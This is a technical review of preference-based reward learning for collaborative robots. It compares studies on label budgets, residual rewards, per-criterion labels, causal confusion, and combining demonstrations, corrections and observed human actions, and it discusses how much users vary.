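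Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on six Meta-World tasks that the network had not trained on, using a twentieth of the largest number of labels given to PEBBLE. They used 200 labels for closing a window and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The robot reached nearly 100% success on almost all tasks, and in three of them it did nearly as well with half as many labels.

Those labels came from a program, but budgets of this size also made it possible to ask people. One user, an expert in this kind of learning, gave 36 labels to teach a simulated point to move to a goal, 48 to teach a simple arm to reach a target, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Three more people with experience of robot learning taught the reaching task with 48 labels each. The few-shot method did better than PEBBLE for all four people, and its performance dropped only when fewer than about 75%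 of a person's answers agreed with the task's reward function. Hejna and Sadigh had to let users skip queries, because the pairs that caused the most disagreement among copies of the network often looked identical to a person.

The exception was the door task, where PEBBLE made real progress from human labels. This was probably because the robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, whereas the pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first.

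These small numbers depend on pre-training with many artificial labels. For the Meta-World tasks, Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained the network on ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 artificial labels per variation, or 1.5 million in total. For the moving point they used 64,000, after which the user only had to convey the goal's position, which is two numbers. Seven error-free labels could in principle narrow such a goal down to 1/128 of the area, so 36 labels is not strikingly few once pre-training has established what kind of goal to look for. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better if a new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

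Policies trained in simulation were also tested on a real Franka arm. After 200 simulated labels, the arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm with PEBBLE. Both distances exceed the 2.5 cm limit that the study set for success.

### Teaching only the preference

Most collaborative robots will arrive with some skill, and Wang and colleagues use it to reduce the number of labels the user must give. Retraining a capable policy on the user's reward network can damage that skill, because the reward network may capture little about the basic task. So they leave the policy unchanged and train a second network to adjust its actions. At each moment the policy proposes ten actions, ranked from most to least likely. Training keeps the adjusted actions close to the originals while encouraging the most likely ones to be those that the user's reward network scores highest.

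They tested this on a simulated arm that fed simulated users, gave them drinks or scratched an itch. The users were neutral, cautious or impatient, and each gave 5,000 labels per task. With the neutral user, the original policy fed successfully in 92% of attempts, the adjusted one in 88%, and a fully retrained one in 73%. A method that learned from scratch with a rough task reward succeeded in 41%, though its developers had used 50,000 labels.

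The adjusted robot also scored far higher on preferences, 51 against 11 for the original. But Wang and colleagues measured this with the learned reward network itself, so a robot that exploited the network's mistakes would also score well. Their user study is better evidence. A real robot arm fed eight people with a spoon, and each person gave 200 labels, ten on feeding trials with the arm and 190 on videos. They rated the adjusted robot significantly higher than both the original and the retrained one for satisfaction and personalisation. The retrained robot seemed more personal than the original but no more satisfying, and it sometimes did not bring the spoon close enough to the mouth. The study tested only 200 labels per person, so it doesn't show whether 50 would have been enough.

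A year later, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, kept what was already known in the reward function rather than in the policy:

reward = rough known reward + learned correction

The rough reward might be an engineer's formula, such as a penalty for the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, or it might come from a language model or demonstrations. The network learns only the correction, which lies between −1 and 1, and takes the rough reward's value as an input. Because the rough reward draws the arm towards the object from the start, the user soon has meaningful segments to compare.

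The standard schedule in these tests was 50 simulated labels every 5,000 steps of practice, for a total of 5,000 labels. When Cao and colleagues cut this to five labels each time, 500 in all, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Residual models with a rough reward from an engineer or a language model still succeeded at least 85% of the time. Residual models with a reward from demonstrations had trouble with so few labels, because the demonstrations covered too few situations. The labels were still necessary, since robots that trained on the rough rewards alone never succeeded more than 60% of the time.

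When Cao and colleagues reversed the engineer's rough reward formula, the robot still learned to press a button every time, because the network could learn that low values went with preferred behaviour. In a second task, unlocking a door, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed formula than with PEBBLE.

### When people prefer the lower score

A simulated user in these studies adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. Cao and colleagues also asked five volunteers to teach a simulated arm to open a window, using up to 400 labels. The residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. But Cao and colleagues show one pair of segments and report that, in comparisons like it, most labellers preferred the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

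They don't report how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown. The interface displayed each segment's total score above the animation to help with close calls, so people went against the score while they could see it. This is unsurprising for the window task, because its formula rewards the hand for being near the handle and the window for being near its open position, but has no term for smooth or direct movement.

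With simulated users, the same formula produces the labels and defines the behaviour the robot should learn. A figure such as 500 labels is therefore the number needed to recover a formula from answers that never contradict it. Real answers may depend on things outside the formula, so the robot may need more of them to do well by the formula's standard, and doing well by that standard may still not please the person. When Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the simulated labels at random, one existing method succeeded at pressing a button only 16% of the time, while the residual models with the two better rough rewards stayed above 90%. But people who care about smoothness don't disagree with the formula at random, so we can't infer the effect of their labels from this test.

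The difference also affects how to interpret Hejna and Sadigh's finding that performance declined below 75% agreement. They counted an answer as wrong when it contradicted the task's reward function. That is fair when the user only has to say which arm is closer to a marked target, but in a handover it would mean counting some people's preferences as mistakes.

### Several labels from one comparison

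Part of the difficulty is that one label has to express several judgements. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put toast on a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which run is better overall, but they can easily say which is cleaner.

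Torne and colleagues therefore ask for a label on each of several criteria. The labeller watches two complete runs and says, for each criterion, which run is better or that they are equal. In the toast task, labellers wrote their own criteria, using 41 different names, while the researchers fixed the list for the other three real tasks. A single reward network takes the criterion's name and the video as input, so what it learns about "speed" can also help it score "fast". The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, the pre-trained model from the ball and radio studies, with each run's scores written into the instruction. To get good behaviour, the operator writes high scores into the instruction.

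The table compares this with asking for one overall label per pair, on either the same number of pairs or many more. With the extra pairs, the number of labels was about the same in every task except folding shorts, where Torne and colleagues stopped at 1,336 overall labels because matching the number would have cost too much. Each success rate comes from 20 runs.

| Task | Pairs compared | Criteria | Label per criterion | One overall label, same pairs | Overall labels, more pairs |
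|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 5 | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 5 | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10 | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 3 | 81% | 43% | 19% |

The new method averaged 75%, which is 38 percentage points above the next best method, which used no preference labels and only imitated the demonstrations and the robot's successful runs. The cube task favours the new method, whose criteria specify the bowl, because an overall label can't indicate which bowl someone has in mind. Without the cube task, the lead is 33 points.

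Counting only the pairs underestimates the work. Labelling was about 1.85 times as fast per label when people judged several criteria on the same video, so a pair with five criteria took about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall label. The 295 toast comparisons therefore took roughly as long as 800 overall labels. The robot also began with 100 to 148 demonstrations for three of the tasks, and in all four the labellers judged between 128 and 400 of the robot's own runs.

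The same labels can serve different wishes, which may be the more interesting result for a robot with many users. In a simulated task, the fast demonstrations all put a nut on the left peg, and those for the right peg were all slow. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy took 253 steps on average, compared with 348 for a policy that imitated the demonstrations. The same policy could also switch to the left peg on request. A new user could perhaps get a faster or more careful robot by asking for different scores, without providing any labels, but this was not tested. Someone also has to choose the scores, and Torne and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work.

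### When the network learns the wrong feature

A network that learns its own features can learn one that is only correlated with what the user wants. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every query, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The user always prefers the large box, so the network can predict every answer from colour alone. If the robot is later given a large blue box and a small red one, it may pick up the red one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this to a game-playing program that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there.

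Some of these coincidences happen by chance, and more labels remove them quickly. Suppose a network considers 100 irrelevant features, each with an even chance of matching any given answer. After five labels, about three of them will have matched every answer. After 20, the chance that even one has matched them all is about one in 10,000. A network can form far more than 100 features, so with few labels there is a real risk that some will match by chance. But the coincidence in box colour is built into the queries, so 20 more labels on red and blue boxes would not remove it.

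In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated labels for each of three tasks, tested them on pairs held back from training, and let a robot practise using each network's score as its reward.

| Simulated task | Correct predictions on held-back pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
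|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored these poor policies above the good ones, so too little training alone does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the segments showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of a smaller distance. Both give the same ranking in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

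Removing irrelevant measurements from the network's input helped a lot in the reaching task, and performance got steadily worse as Tien and colleagues left more of them in. But a designer who could tell which measurements are irrelevant would already know most of what the network was supposed to learn. Accuracy on held-out pairs was no guide either, since higher accuracy sometimes went with worse behaviour.

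Tien and colleagues collected all the labels before the robot began to practise. In the full procedure, users also give labels during practice, so they would see the spoon going behind someone's head and rate that segment lower. Tien and colleagues recommend asking for labels repeatedly for this reason. Cao's volunteers gave all 400 labels in the first 200,000 steps of practice, and Hejna and Sadigh's users also finished labelling before the robot finished practising. Once the labelling stops, nobody corrects the network if the robot finds a new way to earn a high score.

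Hwang and colleagues ask the user for a short reason with each label, such as "because it picks up the large box". They turn the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of a segment, and train the network so that differences along that direction explain the preference. In simulated tests, this made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed, and improved the robot's performance on new tasks by up to a factor of two.

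Labeling each criterion separately helps in a similar way, but the network can still confuse features that occur together. If every clean run with the toast was also slow, it could learn to score slowness as hygiene.

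## Does combining demonstrations, labels and the person's own actions lower the number?

Demonstrations and preference labels have different weaknesses, so a robot can get a rough idea of what the person wants from a demonstration and use labels to settle the details. If the robot shares the work with the person, it can also learn from what the person does. Each extra kind of signal should reduce the number of examples the person has to give on purpose, as long as the robot interprets the signals correctly.

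### Several signals in one belief

The robot can treat every signal as a choice in which the person accepts some options and rejects others. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, use the usual choice model in this form:

P(signal) = sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted options / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

When a person gives a demonstration, they accept one trajectory and reject everything else the robot could have done. When they press a button to mark the robot's last action as unacceptable, they reject that action and accept all the others.

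Suppose the only possible handovers are A (quick and close), B (slower, with more room) and C (slow and very close), β is 5, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to the cautious and the hurried weights.

| Signal | Accepted | Rejected | Probability if cautious | Probability if hurried | Belief in cautious weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label preferring B to A | B | A | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
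| Demonstration of B | B | A, C | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| "Unacceptable" after the robot does A | B, C | A | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

The robot multiplies the probabilities, so after all three signals its belief in the cautious weights is above 0.99. Multiplying them treats the signals as independent. But a person might give all three signals because they dislike A for a single reason that no feature describes, and the robot would count that reason three times.

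The robot can use the same probabilities to choose what kind of question to ask. INQUIRE, the framework Candon and colleagues build on, lets it choose both the kind of question and the specific question. In the example, a label on A and B is expected to give 0.50 bits and a demonstration 0.45. Showing A and asking whether it is acceptable is also expected to give 0.45 bits, but doing the same with C only 0.05. A yes-or-no question about A is therefore expected to give almost as much information as the label, and the person has to watch one handover instead of two.

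### One demonstration, then questions

In DemPref, a method Palan and colleagues published in 2019, the robot forms its initial belief about the weights from one or more demonstrations, then refines that belief by asking preference queries.

They tested it on a simulated car, a lunar lander and a reaching arm. With one demonstration, the robot's weights were as accurate after ten queries as they were without a demonstration after 30 queries for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. One demonstration therefore saved 10 to 25 queries. Each task had only one simulated user, whose weights the researchers had tuned by hand, and a program produced the demonstrations by planning with those weights. The paper mentions only 25 queries per run, so the figures of 30 and 35 presumably come from longer runs or from extending the curves.

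More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the lander, but for the car they were better only during the first ten queries. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so each additional one made the robot's belief less accurate.

In the handover example, suppose a cautious person struggles with the controls and guides the arm through A by mistake. If the robot assumes a β of 5 for demonstrations, its belief in the cautious weights falls from 0.50 to 0.09. After three such mistakes, it takes four correct labels to bring that belief back to 0.86. If the robot assumes a β of 1 for demonstrations, two correct labels after the same three mistakes bring it to 0.95. This is a good reason to set β much lower for demonstrations than for labels, as Bıyık and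 colleagues did.

Palan and colleagues also found two ways to learn more from each query. One was to ask for a full ranking of the options instead of only the favourite, which let the robot learn as much from three options as it had from five. The other was to include the demonstration as an extra option in every query, and to replace it with any new trajectory the user preferred. When the robot started from a poor demonstration of driving, it learned as much from ten of these queries as it otherwise would from far more than 25. When it started from a good demonstration, it learned as much from ten as it otherwise would from about 20.

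### Why demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues (2020) argue that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it comes, because the person decides what to demonstrate, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. If the demonstration shows that someone likes slow handovers, for example, the robot can skip speed and ask about distance.

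There is a proof that a demonstration followed by questions gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse order, but the proof has a gap when the robot asks more than one question. It assumes that the questions chosen after the demonstration are at least as informative as any others the robot could then ask. That is true of a single question, but the robot builds a longer series by picking one question at a time, which does not always produce the most informative series.

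Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random users in each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 queries. The learned weights were consistently but only slightly more accurate when the demonstration came before the queries. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy much more than changing the order did, especially after only a few queries.

In the DemPref study, 15 participants each taught a Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. The researchers chose these amounts because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated user, so four extra demonstrations were worth about 15 queries in simulation. The study with people therefore did not test whether combining demonstrations and queries lowers the number needed.

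In tests with real people, participants said significantly more often that the robot trained with queries did the task better, and that they would rather use that system again. The robot that had only demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test layouts than it had during teaching.

People's demonstrations were probably worse than the simulated ones, which would explain why the queries mattered more. The study shows that labels can make up for poor demonstrations, but because no participant taught the robot with queries alone, it doesn't show how many fewer labels a person needs to give after a demonstration. Participants also did not find the combined system easier.

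### Corrections, and no list of features

People who work beside a robot may also push its arm onto a better path while it is moving. Such a correction changes only part of a trajectory, so the robot can learn both where it went wrong and what to do instead. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, combined corrections with demonstrations and labels without giving the robot any predefined features.

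The robot scores behaviour with a neural network, which would normally need far more than a handful of examples. To get more from each demonstration, the computer bends the trajectory slightly in many random ways and trains the network to score the original above the bent versions. It does the same with corrections, which must also score higher than the movement they replaced. A label gives only the comparison the person made. The computer trains the network to minimise the sum of the penalties from all three sources.

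In a simulation with 15 users, an arm learned to carry a cup low over a table or to keep it away from a laptop. Every version of the method got six interactions, either all of one kind or split evenly between two or three kinds. The arm had the lowest regret when it got two demonstrations, two corrections and two labels. With that mixture, it did about as well as a robot that learned from the same mixture but already knew all the features.

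In the other versions, adding more kinds of signal did not steadily improve the result. Six corrections gave lower regret than either three demonstrations and three labels or three corrections and three labels. Mehta and Losey attribute the strength of corrections to timing, because the robot updates after each one and the user's next correction deals with what is still wrong. The simulated user gave all the demonstrations before the first update, so some of them may have repeated what the robot already knew.

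Their comparison with DemPref shows how labels can make learning worse. They simulated 500 users whose preferences depended on three features. Each user gave one demonstration and ten labels. When the robot knew all three features, DemPref learned better than the neural network. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse with each added label because it explained every answer with the two features it had, and by the end the network had lower regret.

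Fifteen people then taught a real Franka arm, five for each of three tasks, again with six interactions per method. The new method had lower regret than two existing methods in all three tasks, and lower regret than a third, a form of behaviour cloning, in one. Teaching with it took about ten minutes, compared with more than 15 for the two methods that practise by reinforcement learning. But no one taught the new method with only one kind of signal, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from combining several kinds. Participants also did not rate it significantly higher than the other methods for letting them give several kinds of feedback.

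### Learning from the person's share of the work

In all of these studies, the person stops working to teach. On a shared task they may have no hands free to guide the arm and no time to compare trajectories, but their own actions can show what they want. Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes gave an early example in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (2017), in which a robot learned how a person liked to divide up a task. The robot passes the parts of a toolbox and holds them in place while the person screws them together. One person may want all the parts on the table first, and another may want each one as late as possible.

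Their robot already knows how to build the box, so it only has to learn a correction:

value of a decision = value for the task + value for this person's preferences

The robot starts an activity if its own best decision is worth at least as much as the best one open to the person, and otherwise it waits. Whenever either of them starts something or waits, the robot stores that decision as a good one, unless the person corrects it, in which case the robot stores the correction. After each finished box, the robot relearns the preference part from everything it has stored.

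With a simulated user who wanted an uncluttered workspace, the average number of mistakes was close to zero after ten boxes. The robot needed fewer corrections if it asked before it acted, because one unwanted action tended to lead to others. It still learned when the user left 40% of its mistakes uncorrected. That user gave fewer corrections at first, but after about five boxes was giving more than a user who corrected every mistake.

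### Making pizza with a robot

Candon and colleagues went further and treated the person's own actions as evidence about how the robot should behave. Their robot passes ingredients from a storage area and the person puts them on a pizza. Both know which ingredients the pizza needs, but only the person knows how the team should work. The total reward is

reward = progress with the pizza + importance × weights × (features of the robot's action + features of the person's action)

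Six of the eight weights concern the order of the ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and the other two concern how many ingredients may be on the shared worktop at once. Because the same weights apply to both partners, the robot can learn about its own job by watching the person do theirs. For example, if the person returns an ingredient when the worktop is crowded, the robot should learn to bring fewer.

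This assumption is reasonable for a preference such as a tidy worktop, but not for every preference. Someone who works fast may still want a slow robot beside them, just as drivers may want a car that drives less aggressively than they do. The robot also assumes that the person picks each action for its immediate reward, without planning ahead.

The person can press one button to mark the robot's last action acceptable and another to mark it unacceptable. In simulation, Candon and colleagues ran 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each, with β at 0.1, 1 or 10. They measured the distance between the learned and true weights, where 0 is a perfect match.

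| Assumed β | Buttons only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all three values | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | about 0.27 | about 0.28 |
| 1 and 10, averaged | about 0.16 | about 0.23 | about 0.09 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages. Combining the signals cut the error substantially at the two higher values of β, but at 0.1 the robot did no better with both signals than with actions alone. The simulated person always pressed the correct button, but a robot that assumes a β of 0.1 treats the presses as nearly random and learns little from them.

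The trial with people took place in a laboratory with a Franka arm and a small tabletop robot called Shutter, which sometimes reminded participants to use the buttons. The 21 participants, most of them students, chose a preference from a list, talked through some examples to check they understood it, and made three pizzas with the robot. The robot worked only towards finishing the pizza and did not adapt to them. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what it would have learned from each kind of signal.

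| Signals | Error in the weights | Robot actions in conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The combination gave the lowest error in the weights, but the overall effect of signal type was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). Buttons alone were significantly worse than the average of the three conditions. Candon and colleagues did not compare the conditions directly and advise caution.

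The robot behaved best when it learned from the person's actions alone. Its lead over the combination was three percentage points, which may well be chance because each figure has a standard error of about six points. With either method, the robot would still have acted against the person's preferences about a third of the time after three pizzas, which few people would consider good enough.

### When the robot misjudges how reliable a signal is

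The errors with people were about four to six times the simulation averages, depending on the kind of signal. People made three pizzas instead of ten, so the robot had much less evidence. They also pressed the buttons only when they chose to, whereas the simulated person pressed the correct one after every robot action. Candon and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people may give a robot less feedback as a collaboration goes on.

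The robot may also have been wrong about how reliable the person was. In a second simulation, the person's actions had a reliability (β) of 1 or 10, and the robot assumed either the right value or the other one. The error after ten pizzas was significantly higher when the robot assumed the wrong value, especially when it took an unreliable person for a reliable one. A wrong assumption about the buttons mattered less, raising the error from 0.10 to 0.12. The error was highest when the robot was wrong about both.

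Suppose a person prefers adding cheese before sauce by a margin of 1 and has a β of 1. They will add the cheese first 73% of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 10 would expect someone with that margin to do so almost every time, so it infers from the 73% that the margin is only 0.1, a tenth of its real size. Watching the person make more pizzas would not correct this error, because they would still add the cheese first 73% of the time.

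In the trial with people, Candon and colleagues set both values of β for each participant from a single practice pizza, which offers few choices. If someone chooses ten times between two actions that differ by a margin of 1 and picks the better one eight times, the best estimate of β is 1.4. With nine better choices it is 2.2, and with ten it has no upper limit. One slip during practice can therefore change how the robot interprets everything the person does afterwards. People may also be less reliable while getting used to the robot and the buttons.

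The trial was not designed to separate these causes. But the simulation shows that a wrong β can reduce or remove the benefit of a second signal, and that benefit was already small with people.

### Do more kinds of signal always help?

In theory, an additional signal can't reduce what the robot knows on average if the robot has the right features and the right β for each signal. In the studies, additional poor demonstrations hurt the reaching arm when β was too high and the robot trusted them too much, and labels made DemPref worse when a feature was missing.

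The argument also leaves out the person's time. In the tests by Mehta and Losey, the number of interactions was fixed, so each added kind of signal left room for fewer examples of the others. Mixing all three kinds was still worthwhile, but replacing half of the corrections with labels was not. A person with ten minutes to spare faces the same choice. Watching them make the pizza takes no extra time, because they have to make it anyway, so even a small gain from watching is worth having. By the reasoning of Bıyık and colleagues, the robot should also watch before it asks anything, so it can skip questions that the person's work has already answered.

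Recent work outside shared tasks is also mixed. Torne and colleagues found that labels on several criteria helped a lot when added to demonstrations, while Cao and colleagues found that a rough reward learned from demonstrations was a poor basis for learning from a few hundred labels. Neither study varied the kinds of signal while keeping the person's total effort fixed.

Using several signals does let the robot check them against each other. Mehta and Losey describe someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. That person can still easily say which of two complete movements is better. If the labels keep contradicting the demonstrations, the robot could lower the β it assumes for demonstrations instead of averaging the two.

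To do this, the robot would have to learn the reliability of each signal, β, along with the weights, as Candon and colleagues propose for future work. Bıyık and colleagues had already worked out how to choose queries when β is unknown. But each β is one more parameter to estimate from the same few examples. A robot that learns from demonstrations, corrections, labels, buttons and the person's own actions must estimate five, more than the number of weights in most of the tasks described here.

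## How much do users differ, and how does that affect reliability?

Candon and colleagues estimated β separately for each participant because some people follow their own preferences more reliably than others. Users also differ in what they want, how skilfully they teach, and what teaching strategy they use. The same person may answer a question differently from one day to the next, because of a slip or because their wishes have changed with the task or over time. A robot can't tell from one surprising answer which of these explanations is right. More labels will correct the robot's belief if the user made a slip, but they can make it more confident in a wrong belief if it misunderstands how the user teaches.

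### People want different things

*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree on how a robot arm should move, and whether one person's preference carries over from one household task to the next. Each participant first demonstrated a task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The robot then reproduced the demonstration in several ways, all on the Pareto front. A motion is on the Pareto front if no other motion does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For example, a smooth motion that strays from the demonstrated path and a jerky one that follows it closely can both be on the front, but a motion that is both jerkier and further from the path than another cannot.

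In a first study, 10 people chose from a limited set of options, which let the team check that the options and objectives made sense. In the main study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the options for several tasks while the robot updated its estimate of each person's preference. When a participant started a new task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse the preference it had learned from an earlier task.

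Preferences differed between users and between tasks. The differences between tasks were significant for smoothness in particular, so a person who liked a certain smoothness for the dish did not necessarily like it for the door. ELSP, the publisher, reports that people generally wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. The researchers wrote that "users do not perform demonstrations according to their preferences".

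This finding matters for any method that infers what a person wants from demonstrations alone. The methods described so far allow for random errors in demonstrations, which cancel out as examples accumulate. But if people consistently move more jerkily than they want the robot to, the errors won't cancel out, and a robot with 50 demonstrations will be as wrong about smoothness as one with five, and more confident. Labels avoid this problem because the person judges the robot's motion instead of demonstrating it. The study used only short tasks and a robot arm, so the gap may differ in size for longer tasks or walking robots.

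### Would one good default serve most people?

Hertel and colleagues describe the wish for smooth motion as a trend across users. This supports the view that robots don't need to learn individual preferences at all, since an engineer can build in a preference that nearly everyone shares without asking users for labels. But preferences for smoothness also differed between tasks, so a default can make the robot's motion smoother than the demonstration but can't determine how much smoother it should be for a given task.

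In the radio study by Xu and colleagues, making the more popular of the two settings the default would have suited 11 of the 16 participants. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of all such users it would suit is 44% to 86%, so the study can't show that the default would suit a majority.

There is also evidence that people feel the benefit of a personal setting. In the user study for *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, non-expert participants gave a few demonstrations of how a mobile robot should move around them. They found the controller trained on these demonstrations significantly more comfortable than classical navigation methods. But a classical method isn't the best possible default, and a proper test would compare the personal controllers with one fitted to the average participant.

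A default may also work for some kinds of preference and not for others. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021), a user study of robots that give physical help, uses preferences both to guide which action the robot chooses and to tune how it carries the action out. Nearly everyone may want the screwdriver before the bolts but disagree about how fast it should arrive. A sensible default is cautious and lets the robot learn from there, because a spoon that stops slightly too far away is a nuisance, while a knife that comes closer than someone can bear may make them stop using the robot.

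### People teach differently

Two people who want the same thing may show it in different ways. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person teaching a robot to sort screws into short and long by pointing at one short screw at a time. A "boundary teacher" points at the longest screw that still counts as short, to mark the limit, while a "random teacher" points at any short screw.

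Suppose there are ten screws, from 1 to 10 cm long, and the user counts those up to 4 cm as short. If the robot knows that it has a boundary teacher who makes no mistakes, it can learn the limit from one example. With a random teacher, the robot has to rule out higher limits. A limit of 5 cm would also fit every example, but it gives each one a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/4, so each example multiplies the odds of 5 cm against 4 cm by 0.8. If all limits are equally likely at the start, the robot needs 14 examples, including the 4 cm screw, to be 95% sure.

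A robot sorts badly if it mistakes one type of teacher for the other. If it mistakes a boundary teacher for a random one, a single example at 4 cm leads it to set the limit at 6 cm, the middle of the range it considers possible, and it puts two screws in the wrong box. If it mistakes a random teacher for a boundary teacher, it sets the limit at the length of whichever short screw the person pointed at, and it misplaces 1.5 screws on average.

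Losey and O'Malley's robot assigns a probability to every combination of limit and teaching strategy. If someone points at the 4 cm screw and then at the 2 cm screw, they are probably not marking the limit, so the robot raises the probability of the random strategy and of limits above 4 cm. In a simulation of the screw task with 100,000 users, this robot made fewer errors than robots that assumed the same strategy for everyone. Even when it started by assuming an even split and 90% of the users were boundary teachers, it caught up with a robot that was given each user's strategy.

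These users were programs that kept to one of two strategies, both on the robot's list. Real people may teach in a way that isn't on any list or switch strategies halfway through. Some more recent work takes the opposite approach. Merker and colleagues, for example, have the robot tell people what to attend to, which makes their teaching easier to interpret.

In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), 40 students taught a Fetch robot the names of 25 household objects over five sessions each. Teaching names is different from teaching a preference, but the study shows how much teachers vary when nobody tells them what to do. Participants used 14 different names for a red cup, and 25% used the most common one, "Red Cup". They used three names for the apple, and 90% chose the same one. On average across the 25 objects,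 63% of participants used the most common name. A robot with the best possible default name for each object would therefore misunderstand more than a third of the requests.

Sixteen of the 40 students had programmed robots before. They gave the robot a different number of pictures per object than the other 24 did, but their robots were not significantly better at finding the objects (p = 0.49). The learning method made a large difference. One version of the robot forgot earlier objects when it learned new ones, while the other kept a summary of each. Ayub and colleagues conclude that teaching style did not affect the robot's performance. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and taking pictures leaves less room for skill than steering an arm does.

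### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Steering a robot arm takes skill, and a robot that learns by copying demonstrations also copies the operator's poor technique. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues compared demonstrations from different operators on the same simulated tasks. One proficient operator gave 200 demonstrations of a task, and six operators of mixed skill gave 50 each. Policies usually succeeded less often when trained on the 300 mixed demonstrations than on the proficient operator's 200.

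Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) later reused the same recordings in *FARPLS*, which needed clean examples of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. They replayed the recorded actions in a new scene with five more cans, then kept the human demonstrations that succeeded, stayed within the edges of the tables and took no longer than eight seconds. All 200 demonstrations by the proficient operator passed, compared with 117 of the 300 by mixed operators. This isn't a pure measure of skill, because a demonstration that takes nine seconds may still be a good one. But it means that a person who gives 50 demonstrations may supply anything from 50 usable ones to very few.

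Differences in approach, as well as skill, make a mixed set of demonstrations harder to learn from. Two equally good operators may steer round a laptop on opposite sides, and a network that averages their commands will steer over it. The theory by Foster and colleagues also predicts that more demonstrations will be needed when demonstrators vary. Recent results suggest that pretraining reduces the problem. In the chair task by Xu and colleagues, the pretrained π0.5 handled both orders of assembly, while the network trained from scratch learned only one. But one pair of people deliberately supplied that variety, so the result doesn't show how π0.5 handles demonstrations from poor operators.

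The user of a home robot is usually also its demonstrator, and nobody else knows better what that user wants. A proficient operator could instead teach the task before delivery, so that the user only has to provide preference labels.

### The same person, asked twice

Lyu and colleagues tested how consistently people answer by repeating some questions without telling them. Each of 42 participants compared 115 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can, and ten of the pairs were repeats. Half of the participants used an ordinary interface that showed two videos side by side. The other half used the FARPLS interface, which adds buttons that jump to moments such as a collision, charts that show how unusual a value is, and messages that suggest a break after an inconsistent answer. FARPLS also starts with pairs that cover very different kinds of motion, so that people see the range of what the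 robot can do before they compare similar ones.

People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time with the ordinary interface and 89% of the time with FARPLS, a significant difference. To turn these figures into an error rate, suppose that each answer is wrong with probability e, whatever the person answered before. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(same answer twice) = (1 − e)² + e²

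For 0.79 this gives e = 0.12, and for 0.89 it gives e = 0.06. By the counting argument used earlier, a robot with four weights would need at least 21 labels with the ordinary interface and at least 15 with FARPLS.

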